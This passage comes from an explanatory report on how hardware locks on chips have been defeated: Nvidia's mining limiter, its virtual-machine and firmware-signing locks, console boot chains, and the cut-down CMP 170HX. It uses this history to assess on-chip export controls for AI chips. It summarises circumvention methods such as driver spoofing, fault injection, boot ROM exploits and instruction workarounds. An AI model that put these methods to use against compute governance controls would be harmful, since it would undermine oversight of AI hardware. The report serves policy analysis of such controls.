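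The owner's software can't reach an outside sensor, but the operator still decides what the chip runs. The 97% figure applies to honest operators. Nvidia's limiter also worked well against ordinary mining software, but it failed against software that developers had rewritten to get past it. A commercial developer hiding a large training run would have more time and money to disguise it than went into the four strategies in the study.

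Mining should also have been easier to recognise than AI training. The Ethereum network paid only for correct answers to one exact, public calculation, so miners had little room to change the work. An AI developer can change the size of the model, the order of the operations and the method of updating the parameters and still get a useful model. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* mentions that customers might also add noise to their use of the hardware, or split one job among several accounts, cloud providers or clusters. The telemetry study cites an argument by Seferis and Fist (2025) that authorities could detect such splitting if they could classify the work on each machine. Both this method and a meter that counted only training computation would therefore depend on the classifier.

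However, disguising a workload can slow it down. For about nine months, miners who used NBMiner's workaround lost roughly 30% of their speed. A similar loss on a large training cluster would be expensive, though a developer with no legal alternative might well accept it. AI controls could also avoid giving attackers quick feedback. If a detector reported silently to an inspector instead of slowing the chip, an operator would not know whether a disguise had worked until the inspector followed up.

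### The theft from Nvidia

In February 2022 a criminal group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's systems and claimed to have taken a terabyte of data. Nvidia confirmed that the attacker had leaked employee credentials and some proprietary information (Reuters' *Nvidia says employee, company information leaked online after cyber attack* (2022)).

The group first demanded that Nvidia issue a firmware update removing the limiter from the whole RTX 30 series, and threatened to publish a folder of hardware files if the company refused, according to the security firm Sophos. It also claimed to have the limiter's algorithm and threatened to leak it (Sims, in *Nvidia attackers threaten to leak mining-limiter bypass algorithm*). When the extortion failed, the group offered to sell a bypass for $1 million plus a share of the proceeds, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks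 Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), an official US inquiry. The Board could not establish whether anyone bought it.

NiceHash released its full unlock a little over two months after the theft. It kept its method secret, so the stolen files could have helped, but there is no public evidence that they did, and miners had already recovered most of the speed without them. PC Gamer thought Lapsus$ never got the chance to publish its own bypass because police had apparently arrested several members.

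The leak included two certificates that Nvidia had used to sign Windows software. They expired in 2014 and 2018, according to HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware*, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with expired certificates. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* explains that a stricter signing rule applied only to certificates issued after 29 July 2015. Within days, criminals were using the stolen certificates to make malware look like Nvidia's software.

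Windows uses these certificates to check where software comes from. A chip checks its firmware against a different key, which nobody is reported to have obtained in the leak. Anyone who stole that key could sign altered firmware for every chip that trusted it. If the keys are fixed at the factory, as on the H100, the vendor may be unable to make chips already sold reject the thief's signatures, unless it built in a replacement key and a way to cancel the old one. Requiring an operating licence would add a second valuable key, the one used to sign the permissions.

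Vendors can keep a signing key in a sealed device that never releases it, and require several employees to approve each signature. That makes the key harder to steal, but employees can still approve the wrong thing, deliberately or by accident. The mistaken RTX 3060 driver had a valid signature from Nvidia itself. Lapsus$ also advertised for insiders at target companies to its tens of thousands of Telegram followers. An AI control would give bribers a stronger motive, since one dishonest employee with signing authority could be worth more to a smuggler than a laboratory full of equipment.

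The Board found that Lapsus$ had eight to ten known members, some of them teenagers, and relied mostly on well-known tools. It asked how companies that this group had breached so easily would fare against well-resourced criminals or states.

### Whether the delay kept cards for gamers

The limiter may have partly succeeded even though miners eventually defeated it. The LHR cards went nearly a year without a full unlock, and mining was much more profitable during that year than afterwards. Smith put the profit from an unrestricted RTX 3060 at about $5 a day in March 2021, more than five times the 90 cents estimated above for May 2022.

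But halving the speed did not make mining unprofitable. At $2.50 a day, a $329 card would still have paid for itself in about four and a half months. It would really have taken somewhat longer, because few buyers could find a card at list price and electricity costs may not have halved along with the speed. The limiter made these cards less attractive than unrestricted ones, but miners who could not get an unrestricted card still had a reason to buy a limited one.

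Sales figures do not show how many miners the limiter deterred. Over 80% of the RTX 30-series gaming GPUs that Nvidia shipped in the quarter to 1 August 2021 had it (Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2022 Results*). This figure counts restricted cards, not the people who bought them, and NBMiner restored 70% of the cards' mining speed that August. The figure therefore does not support the suggestion in TechSpot's *Nvidia's quarterly revenue reaches an all-time high of $6.5 billion* that most of the cards had gone to gamers. In the next quarter, nearly all of Nvidia's RTX 30-series desktop cards had the limiter, but its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that Nvidia could not see how much mining affected overall demand (TweakTown's *NVIDIA opens up a can of Whoop Ass in Q3 2021*).

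Miners also bought fewer of Nvidia's dedicated mining cards than it had hoped, with sales of $266 million in the August quarter against a forecast of $400 million. Nvidia expected minimal sales after that. Its gaming cards were often better for mining. In AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*, an unrestricted RTX 3060 Ti mined almost twice as much per watt as the best of the new mining cards.

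Card supply seems to have followed the price of Ethereum more closely than the state of the limiter. In August 2021, with the limiter on most new cards, Nvidia still expected the shortage to last through 2022 (HotHardware's *NVIDIA Crushes Q2 Earnings On Booming Gaming Demand*). When NiceHash released the full unlock in May 2022, Ethereum had lost half its peak value and high-end cards were only just returning to list price. If the limiter had been deterring many miners, the unlock should have led them to start buying cards again. Instead, Nvidia's gaming revenue fell 44%, to $2.04 billion, in the quarter that began that month (Nvidia, 2022). Falling demand from gamers may account for much of the drop, so this is weak evidence about the limiter's earlier effect, but it suggests that by then miners cared more about the price of Ethereum than about the speed of their cards.

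## Nvidia's locks on virtual machines

Nvidia's mining limiter had to detect what a program was doing, and developers kept rewriting their programs until it couldn't. Two other Nvidia locks used simpler checks, one for whether a card was running inside a virtual machine and one for the card's model. Owners got past both by giving the driver false information.

A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software. A program called a hypervisor divides one physical computer into several of them, each with its own operating system. Companies use virtual machines to let staff work on a central server from a light laptop, and cloud providers use them to rent one server to many customers. A hypervisor can give one virtual machine a whole graphics card, which is called passthrough. It can also split a card so that several virtual machines each appear to have their own, as NVIDIA's documentation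 for its card-splitting product, vGPU, explains.

Nvidia charged extra for sharing a GPU between virtual machines partly because the feature costs money to provide. It needs a lot of supporting software, which Nvidia has to test with the makers of professional applications, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Virtualization Unlocked On Gaming GPUs via Hack*. Few people outside a business need the feature, so it also identifies customers who can pay more. Nvidia therefore reserved vGPU for professional cards and sold a licence for the software on top. According to Lunit's *Configuring a GPU in VM Environment ESXi*, vGPU stops working when a 90-day trial ends. The professional cards were also much more expensive than gaming cards. Morris (2018) put a high-end GeForce gaming card at upwards of $700 and a Tesla V100, a data-centre card, at nearly $10,000.

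### The driver check on GeForce cards

A hypervisor normally identifies itself to the operating systems running on it. Williamson (2014) reported on *kvm*, a mailing list for developers of Linux's built-in hypervisor, that Nvidia's latest Windows driver checked for this identification and refused to run if it found it. While that driver was still the latest, Williamson, who worked for the Linux company Red Hat, posted a change that let the owner of the physical computer hide the identification, and the driver then worked normally.

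Nvidia did not present its driver's refusal to run in virtual machines as a lock. A customer complained on its forum, in *Code 43 "known bug" with Windows driver under KVM/Qemu*, that Nvidia had apparently classed the fault as a known bug it would not fix, and guessed that Nvidia wanted to keep cheap cards out of data centres. The guess is plausible because the same driver ran in virtual machines on the more expensive professional cards without users having to hide the virtual machine from it.

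Virtual machines also became harder to hide from the driver. In 2014 hiding one identifier was enough. By the end of 2016 a user complained that Nvidia broke workarounds as they appeared, and that he had tried everything he could find online. Hrdina (2016), in *Nvidia And the Infamous Code 43*, replied that the virtual machine now had to be disguised in two places. The check never stopped well-informed owners for long, but it made them repeat the work, and they could not be sure their machines would keep running with a new driver.

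Companies had more reason to be put off by that uncertainty. In February 2016 Red Hat declined to add the workaround to its commercial Linux product, although one of its own developers had written it for the free software underlying that product. Red Hat said that neither it nor Nvidia supported the arrangement. DeVolder (2017) filed a request for the feature on behalf of a Red Hat customer, who supplied the code. The customer had a P400, from the bottom of Nvidia's professional range, so the check also affected some professional buyers.

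Nvidia dropped the check at the end of March 2021, almost seven years after Williamson's patch. Its notice, which Wccftech's *NVIDIA Officially Enables GPU Passthrough On GeForce Graphics Cards* reprints, suggested that the change would help Linux users who wanted to play Windows games and developers who tested on both systems. According to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Enables Beta Support For Virtualization On GeForce GPUs*, the cards needed no hardware changes because the chips had always had the capability.

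People had been using GPU passthrough for years, so someone on a mailing list asked what was new. Kozicki's reply in *NVIDIA has enabled GPU passthrough beta support for a Windows virtual machine* (2021) listed "commitment from NVidia" first. Unraid, which sells software for home servers and had offered the feature unofficially for some time, made a similar point in *NVIDIA Adds Official Support for Virtualizing GeForce GPUs* (2021). It expected customers to stop worrying that a driver update would break their machines.

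### Sharing one card among several machines

Nvidia's notice covered only one virtual machine per card, so anyone who wanted to share a card among several still had to buy a professional model. Within two weeks, *Hack allows unlocking GPU virtualization functionality on consumer NVIDIA cards* (Subramaniam, 2021) reported a free program that removed this restriction too. According to Open-IOV's *VGPU Unlock*, Jonathan Johansson wrote the program.

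Every card reports an identification number to its computer, and Nvidia's driver used that number to decide whether virtual machines could share the card. HotHardware's *How To Unlock NVIDIA Virtualization On GeForce GPUs* explains that the restriction was entirely in software. An unlocking program therefore only had to substitute the number of a professional card with the same features. As a result, one published program worked on several generations of cards, and it made no change to the card that an inspector could later find.

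Both locks failed because the check ran on a computer that the owner controlled and trusted what that computer said about itself.

The sharing lock had lasted much longer than the check on virtual machines. It held for seven years after Nvidia began selling the oldest affected cards, the Maxwell generation, in 2014. The lock was simple, so it probably lasted that long because few hobbyists wanted the feature.

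The unlock did not work on every generation. A table in the community guide *How does vGPU work?* lists most consumer cards from the Maxwell, Pascal and Turing generations as usable, along with the Titan V. It lists no usable consumer cards with the large chip from the Ampere generation, which Nvidia launched in 2020, and the guide tells readers not to expect any. Tom's Hardware listed that chip as supported in 2021, but the guide's table is later and more likely to reflect what owners found.

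The trick probably stopped working because Nvidia began using hardware to divide its cards. Virtuozzo's *Preparing nodes for GPU virtualization* explains that software divided Nvidia's older cards, whereas Ampere and later cards use a standard called SR-IOV, in which the card presents itself to the computer as several devices. SUSE's *NVIDIA Virtual GPU for KVM Guests* describes the same difference between Volta and Ampere. A driver that misidentified an older gaming card as a professional one could divide it in software, but an Ampere card's hardware has to offer the extra devices, and a driver with the wrong model number can't create them.

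It is less clear how Nvidia withholds the feature on newer gaming cards. One participant in the forum thread *SR-IOV on NVIDIA 40x0 or 50x0?* recalled that Nvidia had physically fused it off on everything after the RTX 20 series, but gave no source. On Nvidia's own forum, in *vGPU for consumer hardware*, an owner asked whether the hardware was incapable of SR-IOV. The reply discussed licensing and the cost of support but did not answer the question. Either way, Nvidia had moved control of the feature from the owner's computer to the card, much as Intel did with AVX-512.

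Developers are still trying to bypass the part of the lock that remains in the driver. In late November 2026 Eric Hartford, through the organisation QuixiAI, released nvdriver, a replacement for the core of Nvidia's Linux driver that he built with help from AI tools for reverse engineering. It leaves out the licence checks for vGPU and several other restrictions, according to WinFuture's *Nachgebauter Nvidia-Treiber umgeht GPU-Sperren, steigert Performance* (2026). Linuxiac's *Unofficial NVIDIA Linux Kernel Driver Emerges with CUDA Support* (2026) reports that it had more than 5,800 stars on GitHub by 3 December.

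So far the results are modest. InsiderLLM's *nvdriver Unlocks What NVIDIA Kept From You?* examined the code and found that most of the unlocks were a collection of earlier community work. Only the V100 had been properly tested on real hardware. One RTX 3090 could run computing jobs but froze when another card tried to read its memory, and on the Turing and Ada cards that people tried, the card's own firmware never started. The V100 is a professional card that Nvidia already allows customers to share, so removing its licence check only saves a fee. The project also still loads Nvidia's firmware, so any restrictions that firmware enforces remain.

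AI tools may matter more for breaking future locks than for breaking this one. Reverse-engineering an undocumented driver used to take scarce expertise and a lot of patience, and that difficulty protected some driver locks better than their design did. A government planning a control for chips used in the 2030s should assume that this protection will weaken.

Virtual machines can also share a card with Nvidia's lock left intact. Linuxiac's *virtio-nvgpu Brings Shared NVIDIA GPU Access to Linux KVM Guests* (2026) describes an experimental project that gives several virtual machines access to one card without passthrough.

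### Why large companies kept paying

Nobody seems to have counted the users of either unlock. The surviving accounts mostly come from home users who wanted to play Windows games on a Linux computer, or to run a gaming machine for friends. Tom's Hardware thought that someone with hundreds or thousands of consumer cards might use the sharing unlock to sell remote desktops, but doubted the service would be any good. The sharing unlock didn't work with VMware, a hypervisor common in large companies. Small hosting firms may have used it quietly, but none of the accounts names a hosting firm or large company that did.

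Large companies faced a different restraint, in the terms of Nvidia's software licence. Around New Year 2018 Nvidia changed the licence for its GeForce and Titan drivers to forbid their use in data centres, except for blockchain processing. The Register (2018) found a saved copy of the licence from 31 December 2017 without the clause. The restriction applied to the driver because buyers own their cards outright, but a card is of little use without its driver. Nvidia said it had not designed these cards for data centres. According to Data Center Dynamics, many customers thought it wanted to protect sales of its more expensive Tesla line.

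According to TechRadar's *Here's where Nvidia doesn't want you to run its GeForce GPUs*, Nvidia was worried because deep learning can use low-precision arithmetic, which gaming cards do well, and it could not raise the price of those cards without hurting gamers. The article also raises the question of how Nvidia would enforce its rule on where the cards could run.

No technical lock enforced it. A GeForce card would work in a data-centre server as long as the owner ran it directly rather than inside a virtual machine. At the prices Morris gives, a company that bought a thousand GeForce cards instead of V100s would have saved about $9 million. The V100 was the better card for many jobs, so the real incentive to buy GeForce cards was smaller than this, but still considerable.

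The largest cloud companies nevertheless rent out Nvidia's data-centre cards, partly because these have more memory and suit servers better. But large companies also have lawyers who check licence terms, and they depend on Nvidia for supplies. They can't easily run a service on a setup that Nvidia and their own software suppliers refuse to support. Red Hat followed the same reasoning when it refused to ship a workaround that its own employee had written. Still, some firms trained AI on gaming cards.

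Export controls have to work on people whom contracts don't deter. A smuggler has no supply agreement to lose, and a buyer who has already broken export law will not worry about a licence clause. Contract terms could still help with cloud companies in friendly countries, where the aim is to stop legitimate firms from ignoring violations. Even a weak lock may be enough for those customers, because bypassing it makes a breach deliberate rather than an oversight.

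### Who would maintain a government's lock

Williamson bypassed the GeForce check in 2014, but it kept having an effect until 2021 because Nvidia left it in the driver and refused to support anyone who got around it. Cautious users avoided the workarounds, and hobbyists had to keep repairing theirs. The check lost its effect once Nvidia stopped defending it. By contrast, Nvidia kept its restriction on card sharing after it was broken, on hardware where the published unlock no longer worked. The date of the first break is therefore a poor guide to how long a lock stays useful unless one also knows what the vendor did next.

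Nvidia defended these locks because they protected sales of expensive cards. It could drop the GeForce check with little loss while sharing a card among virtual machines still required a professional model. A chip maker would not have that reason to maintain an export lock, but someone would still have to watch for workarounds, write and sign new firmware, and run any servers the control relied on.

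The maker is the obvious candidate to find and fix flaws, because it has the signing keys and understands the design. But the work would benefit someone else, and the maker would lose interest once it stopped selling the chip. The US Commerce Department has the motive but can't repair firmware without the maker's help. It could pay an outside laboratory to look for flaws, and allow exports of new chips only if the maker fixes old ones. Server makers are a poor choice, judging by the motherboard firms that advertised AMD's hidden cores.

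An on-chip control could also need maintenance long after the chip's first owner has finished with it. The V100 was already on sale when Morris priced it in January 2018, and Hartford tested his new driver on one almost nine years later. WinFuture describes the driver's intended users as people running AI models on second-hand data-centre cards.

If maintenance stopped, a location check would keep reporting, but any known flaw would stay unpatched. Operating licences would expire, disabling every chip whose lock was still intact. Expiry is safer for the government, but it would also disable lawful owners' chips, giving them good reason to demand a permanent unlock.

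## Signed firmware and the start-up code of games consoles

Nvidia's virtual-machine locks failed because the check ran on the owner's computer. Games consoles, and Nvidia's own graphics cards since 2014, do the check on the chip and run only code that the vendor has signed. According to 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), a firmware consultancy's notes on a security conference, console makers sell consoles for less than they cost to make and earn the money back on games. That makes piracy a threat to the whole business, so console makers have strong reasons to build a lock that keeps out the console's owner.

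### How a chain of trust works

Microsoft's original Xbox, released in 2001, was one of the first major consoles with a cryptographic chain of trust. Prado's *Breaking the console* describes the steps. When the console started, a small program hidden in one of its chips decrypted and checked a second program, the bootloader. The bootloader did the same for the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the kernel then checked the signature on each game. An altered game would fail the kernel's check, and an altered kernel would fail the bootloader's.

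Nothing checks the first program, and the vendor can't correct it because it is part of the silicon. Microsoft also relied on keeping it secret, but by 2002 Andrew Huang, a researcher at MIT, had recovered the program by reading it as it travelled between two chips on the circuit board. This eventually allowed people to write their own start-up code.

Programs later in the chain have flaws too. Several games for the original Xbox did not check the length of a saved-game file before loading it, so an overlong file could overwrite neighbouring memory (a buffer overflow) and run an attacker's code. Games on that console had the same privileges as the kernel, so a flaw in one game gave an attacker control of the whole machine.

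A vendor can repair flaws in software that runs after the start-up checks. Attackers got into Sony's PlayStation 4 through its web browser and networking code, and Sony closed many of these routes with firmware updates. No one had publicly broken the first stage of the start-up checks, so the console would still accept Sony's new code and reject everyone else's.

But attackers keep looking for new flaws. *The Jailbreak Floodgates Are Opening for Sony's Playstation* (Hawking, 2026) reports that at the end of September 2026 hackers released a PlayStation 5 exploit that worked on firmware up to version 13.60, which Sony had issued in July. Earlier exploits had worked only on old firmware, so owners who wanted to unlock a console had to stop updating it. Hawking suspects that AI coding assistants have sped up the search for flaws, though only the hackers could confirm that. If a new exploit followed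 every update within hours, patching would do little to keep consoles locked.

Attackers also broke into the Xbox 360, the successor to the original Xbox, by loading an old kernel with a known flaw, until Microsoft issued an update that stopped the console from starting it. In 2011 two hackers used fault injection to make the same console skip one of its start-up checks. Their equipment was cheap, and Microsoft could fix the weakness only in later versions of the hardware.

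A chain also fails if outsiders obtain the vendor's private key. Sony's signing method for the PlayStation 3 needed a fresh random number for every signature, but Sony used the same number each time. In December 2010, the research group fail0verflow showed that this let anyone calculate the private key from two signatures. George Hotz, another researcher, then published the key, and Sony could not easily withdraw it because the start of the chain depended on it. Getting the key did not require breaking into Sony, whereas Lapsus$ later broke into Nvidia's systems.

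### Nvidia's signed graphics-card firmware

Ritger (2014), in *NVIDIA Falcon Microprocessor Security*, told the developers of Nouveau, an open-source Linux driver for Nvidia cards, that parts of the new Maxwell chips would be accessible only to firmware signed by Nvidia. A security processor inside the GPU checked the signatures. Ritger, who worked at Nvidia, said the list of restricted functions was small but would probably grow with each generation, and expected the decision to be unpopular. Slashdot's *NVIDIA Begins Requiring Signed GPU Firmware Images* reported that the first restrictions mostly concerned temperature control.

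Before this, owners could edit a card's firmware to raise its power limit, change its voltages and adjust its fans, or load the firmware of a better card. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia vBIOS Modding Is Back After Signature Lock Broken* lists these among the freedoms that ended with the GeForce 900 series, and says the signature check also worked against counterfeiters. The most committed overclockers lost the most, because running a card far above its rated speed means changing its power delivery and cooling, which the firmware controls.

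The lock also obstructed people who were not trying to bypass any restriction. Nouveau's developers could no longer write their own firmware for these functions, so they had to wait for Nvidia's. In February 2016, 17 months after Ritger's message, Nvidia released the signed files needed to draw graphics on Maxwell cards (Courbot (2016), in *Signed firmware for NVIDIA Maxwell 2 GPUs*). By November 2017 it still had not supplied the firmware for power management. Larabel (2017), in *GeForce GTX 900 Series Re-Clocking Patches Updated By Karol Herbst*, explains that Nouveau could therefore change clock speeds only on cards whose chip did not control its own fans, such as those in laptops.

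Almost nine years after Ritger's message, TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA BIOS Signature Lock Broken* (2023) announced that two forum members had independently written tools that could put almost any firmware on almost any GeForce card. The headline overstated this, since according to OSnews the tools were supposed to get altered firmware past the signature check only on cards up to the RTX 20 series, which Nvidia had launched in 2018. On newer cards, up to the RTX 4090, they could only load firmware meant for another maker's card.

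A reader of OSnews objected that nobody had broken the signing. The reader said that cards of the same generation share one signing key, so firmware that Nvidia signed for one card has a valid signature on another. On this account, the tools bypassed the check that the firmware belonged on the card, while the chip still rejected altered code. Nobody seems to have settled the matter for the older cards, but the account fits what the tools did on the newer ones. An owner could install a more expensive model's firmware to get its higher power limit, as owners of AMD's RX 5700 did, but could not edit the firmware to set their own limit. Even Hartford's replacement driver loads Nvidia's own firmware, so the signature check on recent cards seems never to have been broken.

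The weak point was what Nvidia's signature covered. Maxwell owners could not modify their cards' firmware, but they could potentially replace it with firmware Nvidia had signed for a related card. Nvidia's accidental driver release had exposed a similar gap, since that driver was genuine but intended for someone else. A maker that sells both restricted and unrestricted AI chips will sign firmware for both, so it would need to include the model number in the signed data and have the chip itself, rather than the installation program, check that number against one in its fuses.

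### The flaw in every Nintendo Switch

The Nintendo Switch went on sale in March 2017 with a Tegra X1, an Nvidia processor also used in tablets and television boxes. On 24 April 2018 Katherine Temkin and the group ReSwitched disclosed a buffer overflow in the chip's boot ROM, in a recovery mode that accepts data over USB. The US government's vulnerability record, NIST's *CVE-2018-6242 Detail*, notes that an attacker needs physical access to the device, which a console's owner already has. The attacker's code ran before the chip had checked any signature, so no later program in the chain could catch it. The method needed no specialised equipment and was a class break, working on every Switch made until then.

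Keeping the flaw quiet would not have helped Nintendo for long. Tom's Hardware reports in *Reported Nvidia Tegra X1-Based Vulnerability Affects Every Nintendo Switch Made To Date* that the group fail0verflow said it had found the same flaw first and had planned to publish two days after ReSwitched did. The NIST record applies to some Tegra processors released before 2016, so the flaw was already in the silicon when Nintendo started selling the console.

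Nintendo had sold 17.79 million Switches by 31 March 2018, just over three weeks before the disclosure (GameSpot's *Nintendo Switch Sales Reach New Heights, As President Retires*). It had sold about 15 million of those in the previous twelve months, so the flaw became public while the console was selling fast. By July, TechRadar put the number of vulnerable consoles at nearly 20 million.

Temkin said at the time that only the factory could correct the boot ROM, as SiliconANGLE's *‘Unpatchable’ Nvidia Tegra X-1 flaw affects Nintendo Switch and other devices* (2018) reports. On 10 July, eleven weeks after the disclosure, a Switch hacker known as SciresM reported that some new units in shops no longer had the flaw. Nvidia had designed the chip with fuses that hold small corrections to the boot ROM. HotHardware's *Nintendo Switch With BootROM Patch Hits Retail And Stymies Homebrew Folks* explains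 that the factory can write these corrections, but then burns another fuse that prevents further changes. The fuses allowed a quick fix for new consoles without a new chip design, but not for consoles already sold.

The corrected units also show how the two kinds of flaw differ. They came with version 4.1 of Nintendo's firmware, which had a separate software weakness, according to Engadget's *Nintendo reportedly closes 'unpatchable' flaw in new Switch units* (2018). Nintendo had largely closed that weakness in version 5.0, so buyers could mostly fix it by installing the update. SciresM therefore advised anyone who wanted a hacked console not to update.

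Cisco (2018), which used the Tegra X1 in some of its own products, did protect devices it had already sold, by releasing an update in June that permanently disabled the recovery mode. The flaw was still in the boot ROM, but an attacker could no longer reach it, even by reinstalling older software. Cisco's customers wanted their devices to be secure, so they had good reason to install the update. A Switch owner who wanted to run unapproved software would have declined it, and an owner who already controlled the boot ROM could avoid even the forced updates that CNAS proposes for AI chips.

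MITRE's *TID-220*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to embedded devices, warns that devices with this type of flaw may have to be replaced with corrected ones. Nintendo left the old consoles in use. A government that found such a flaw in exported AI chips could hardly expect the buyers it was worried about to return the chips.

### Bans and prosecutions

Nintendo could still punish owners through its online service. When the flaw became public, Engadget's *Hackers find an 'unpatchable' way to breach the Nintendo Switch* (2018) suggested that Nintendo might detect hacked consoles and lock them out of online play. By July, according to Game Developer (2018), Nintendo was permanently banning consoles from its network if they had pirated software. Sony also shuts unlocked PlayStation 4 consoles out of its network, and Prado thinks that for people who value online play, this loss outweighs the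 benefits of unlocking.

These bans work because Nintendo runs the servers. An owner who controls every program on the console still can't make Nintendo's computers accept a connection. But a ban doesn't affect someone who plays only offline. Similarly, a company can train an AI model without connecting to the chip maker, so a ban would have little effect on a smuggler. It might deter cloud companies, but licence terms already restrain them.

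The courts helped console makers mainly against people who sold unlocking devices. US copyright law forbids bypassing a lock that protects a copyrighted work, with exemptions that the government reviews every three years. Hawking notes that the current exemptions cover smartphones, smart TVs and routers, but allow console owners to bypass a lock only to repair or replace the optical drive.

Prosecutors used the law against Team Xecuter, a group that had made and sold devices for unlocking the Switch and other consoles since 2013. The US government estimated the group's sales at tens of millions of dollars and its victims' losses at up to $150 million, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Nintendo says it released new Switch hardware to combat hacking*. In February 2022 a judge sentenced one member, Gary Bowser, to 40 months in prison. Bowser's lawyers estimated that he had earned $320,000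 in seven years and called him the least culpable member of the group. Nintendo's lawyer told the court that the company had released new hardware in response to one of the group's tools, and that doing so had required "countless hours of engineering" and changes to its factories and distribution around the world.

The sentence came almost four years after the Tegra flaw became public, which is longer than the three-year life that O'Gara and colleagues assume for an AI accelerator. Prosecution also requires a defendant within reach, so a workshop that unlocked AI chips in a country whose government wanted them would have little to fear from an American court.

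### A console that lasted twelve years

Microsoft launched the Xbox One in 2013, and nobody publicly broke its start-up code until March 2026. Chen (2019), one of the console's designers, said in the talk *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* that after nearly six years no hacker had opened the console to piracy or cheating.

Chen's team assumed that the owner would attack every part of the machine. They trusted only the main processor, because its circuits were too small to modify economically. The owner could replace or imitate everything else, so the processor had to check or encrypt whatever it read from the disk, the flash storage and the working memory. A separate security unit inside the processor ran the chain of trust and used fuses to reject old versions. Each key was available only at the stage of start-up that needed it, so an attacker who got in later could not collect the keys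 from earlier stages.

Several of these choices closed routes that attackers had used before. Huang had read the original Xbox's secret code as it passed between two chips. Attackers on the Xbox 360 had used a debugging connection that stayed open briefly during start-up, a component outside the chain of trust, and weak protection against running old software. On the Xbox One, Microsoft disabled the debugging connections, treated every outside component as untrusted, and recorded revoked software versions in fuses.

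Microsoft also planned for some of the defences to fail. Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the summary of the talk that revealed the break, explains that each layer of software had its own protection and that the keys changed between versions, so someone who broke one version could not decrypt or run the next. The boot ROM was the only critical code that Microsoft could not replace. Its engineers therefore kept it to about 19 kilobytes of executable code, small enough to review thoroughly, and added random delays, repeated checks and circuits to detect disturbances.

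In 2024, however, researchers published a software attack on the Xbox One and its successor. It targeted the kernel in the part of the system that runs apps and did not break the start of the boot chain, so Microsoft could still fix the flaw with an update.

Markus Gaasedelen finally broke the Xbox One's boot ROM by fault injection, disturbing the chip's power supply twice during one start-up. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* reports a success rate of about 1% for each disturbance, or one in 10,000 for both together. He needed millions of restarts to find settings that worked reliably, as well as extensive reverse engineering and custom hardware. The attack gives control before the chip checks any signature, and Microsoft cannot patch it.

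The Xbox One attack is much less useful than the Switch flaw. It works only on the original 2013 model and is impractical for widespread use, according to TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked*. It is also a per-chip break. Each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of success, but a machine can restart a console all day, and 10,000 attempts would take under three hours if each took a second. Most of the effort went into finding the attack. The break also lets researchers decrypt the console's firmware, which could help them find a class break.

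By then the Xbox One's successor had been on sale for more than five years, so the lock had lasted as long as Microsoft needed. An AI control that held for the same time would last several times as long as the chip's useful life.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to the design, because hackers also had less reason to attack the Xbox One. The console sold poorly, according to OpenCritic's *The Xbox One, Once Dubbed Microsoft's "Most Secure Product Ever"*, which meant a smaller market for unlocks. Microsoft also offered a developer mode that let owners run their own software. Slides from the University of Waterloo suggest this as a way for a console maker to delay hacking, since some hackers mainly want the freedom to use their hardware as they like. An export control can't offer a similar compromise, because it withholds the very capability the buyer wants.

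The biggest difference between consoles and AI chips is how much an attacker would pay. 3mdeb reports that Microsoft aimed to make an attack cost more than ten games, or about $600, and assumed that attackers would not spend thousands of dollars on the tools that chip makers use to analyse their own products. That was reasonable for a console, but spending $600 to unlock a $30,000 AI chip would add only 2% to its price.

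## The mining card that became a data-centre accelerator

Nvidia's CMP 170HX is the closest precedent for a locked AI chip because it contains the same silicon as the A100. Nvidia sold the card in 2021 for mining cryptocurrency, with nine tenths of its memory and almost half its processor blocks switched off. In 2026 owners switched nearly all of these back on, first with a free program and then by changing settings that Nvidia had fused into the chip.

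### An A100 cut down for one job

The card went on sale on 1 September 2021 at $4,299, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX 8 GB*. It was the most powerful of the mining cards that Nvidia introduced that year alongside its limiter on gaming cards, and it did not support graphics software. Nvidia seems to have sold it quietly. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX Mining Card Tested, Based on GA100 GPU SKU* (2021) notes that the card was not on Nvidia's website when the YouTube channel Linus Tech Tips tested one that November.

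Nvidia's GA100 chip had 70 active processor blocks on the mining card and 108 on the A100, according to Ernicke in *Nvidia-Mining-GPU*. The memory sits in stacks beside the processor, in the same package. The 8 GB version of the card carried 80 GB in five stacks, but owners could use only a tenth of it. Nvidia also sold a 10 GB version.

Ethereum mining needs fast memory but not much of it. The table that miners had to keep in memory was still under 5 GB in 2021, according to Wilson's *NVIDIA’s CMP 170HX With An Onboard GA100 GPU*. Nvidia therefore left the memory's speed alone and cut back what other buyers might want: memory capacity, the floating-point arithmetic that AI depends on, and the connection to the rest of the computer.

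In one respect this was a better design than the limiter on gaming cards, which had to detect mining while developers kept disguising it. The CMP 170HX did not have to detect anything, because disguising a program that needs 40 GB of memory doesn't make it fit in 8 GB. But the approach works only where the permitted work needs much less of some resource than the forbidden work, as mining does compared with AI. Running AI models and training them differ much less, since both need plenty of memory and fast arithmetic, although large training runs depend more on fast connections between chips.

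### What the restrictions cost in AI work

In *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications*, Xing (2025), an independent researcher, measured how useful the card still was for AI. Xing wanted to know whether discarded mining cards could ease the shortage of computing power that US export controls had caused in places such as mainland China.

Nvidia had cut the card's single-precision arithmetic, which most general-purpose GPU programs use, to roughly a thirty-second of its full speed. The card reached about 0.39 trillion operations per second (TFLOPS), while its 70 active blocks should have reached about 12.6. Double precision, which scientists use for accurate simulations, ran at no more than about 3% of its theoretical speed, and Xing knew of no way to restore it. Integer arithmetic and memory speed were close to normal, as mining required.

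The single-precision limit slowed an instruction that multiplies two numbers and adds a third, but programs could avoid the limit by multiplying and adding in separate instructions. Xing tried this idea, which came from a user's blog, and reached 6.2 TFLOPS, about sixteen times the restricted speed and half the theoretical one. Each program had to be changed before it ran, and PyTorch, one of the most widely used AI frameworks, was too large and complicated to change easily. In half precision, the format AI uses most, PyTorch reached only about 6.3 TFLOPS of a theoretical 50.

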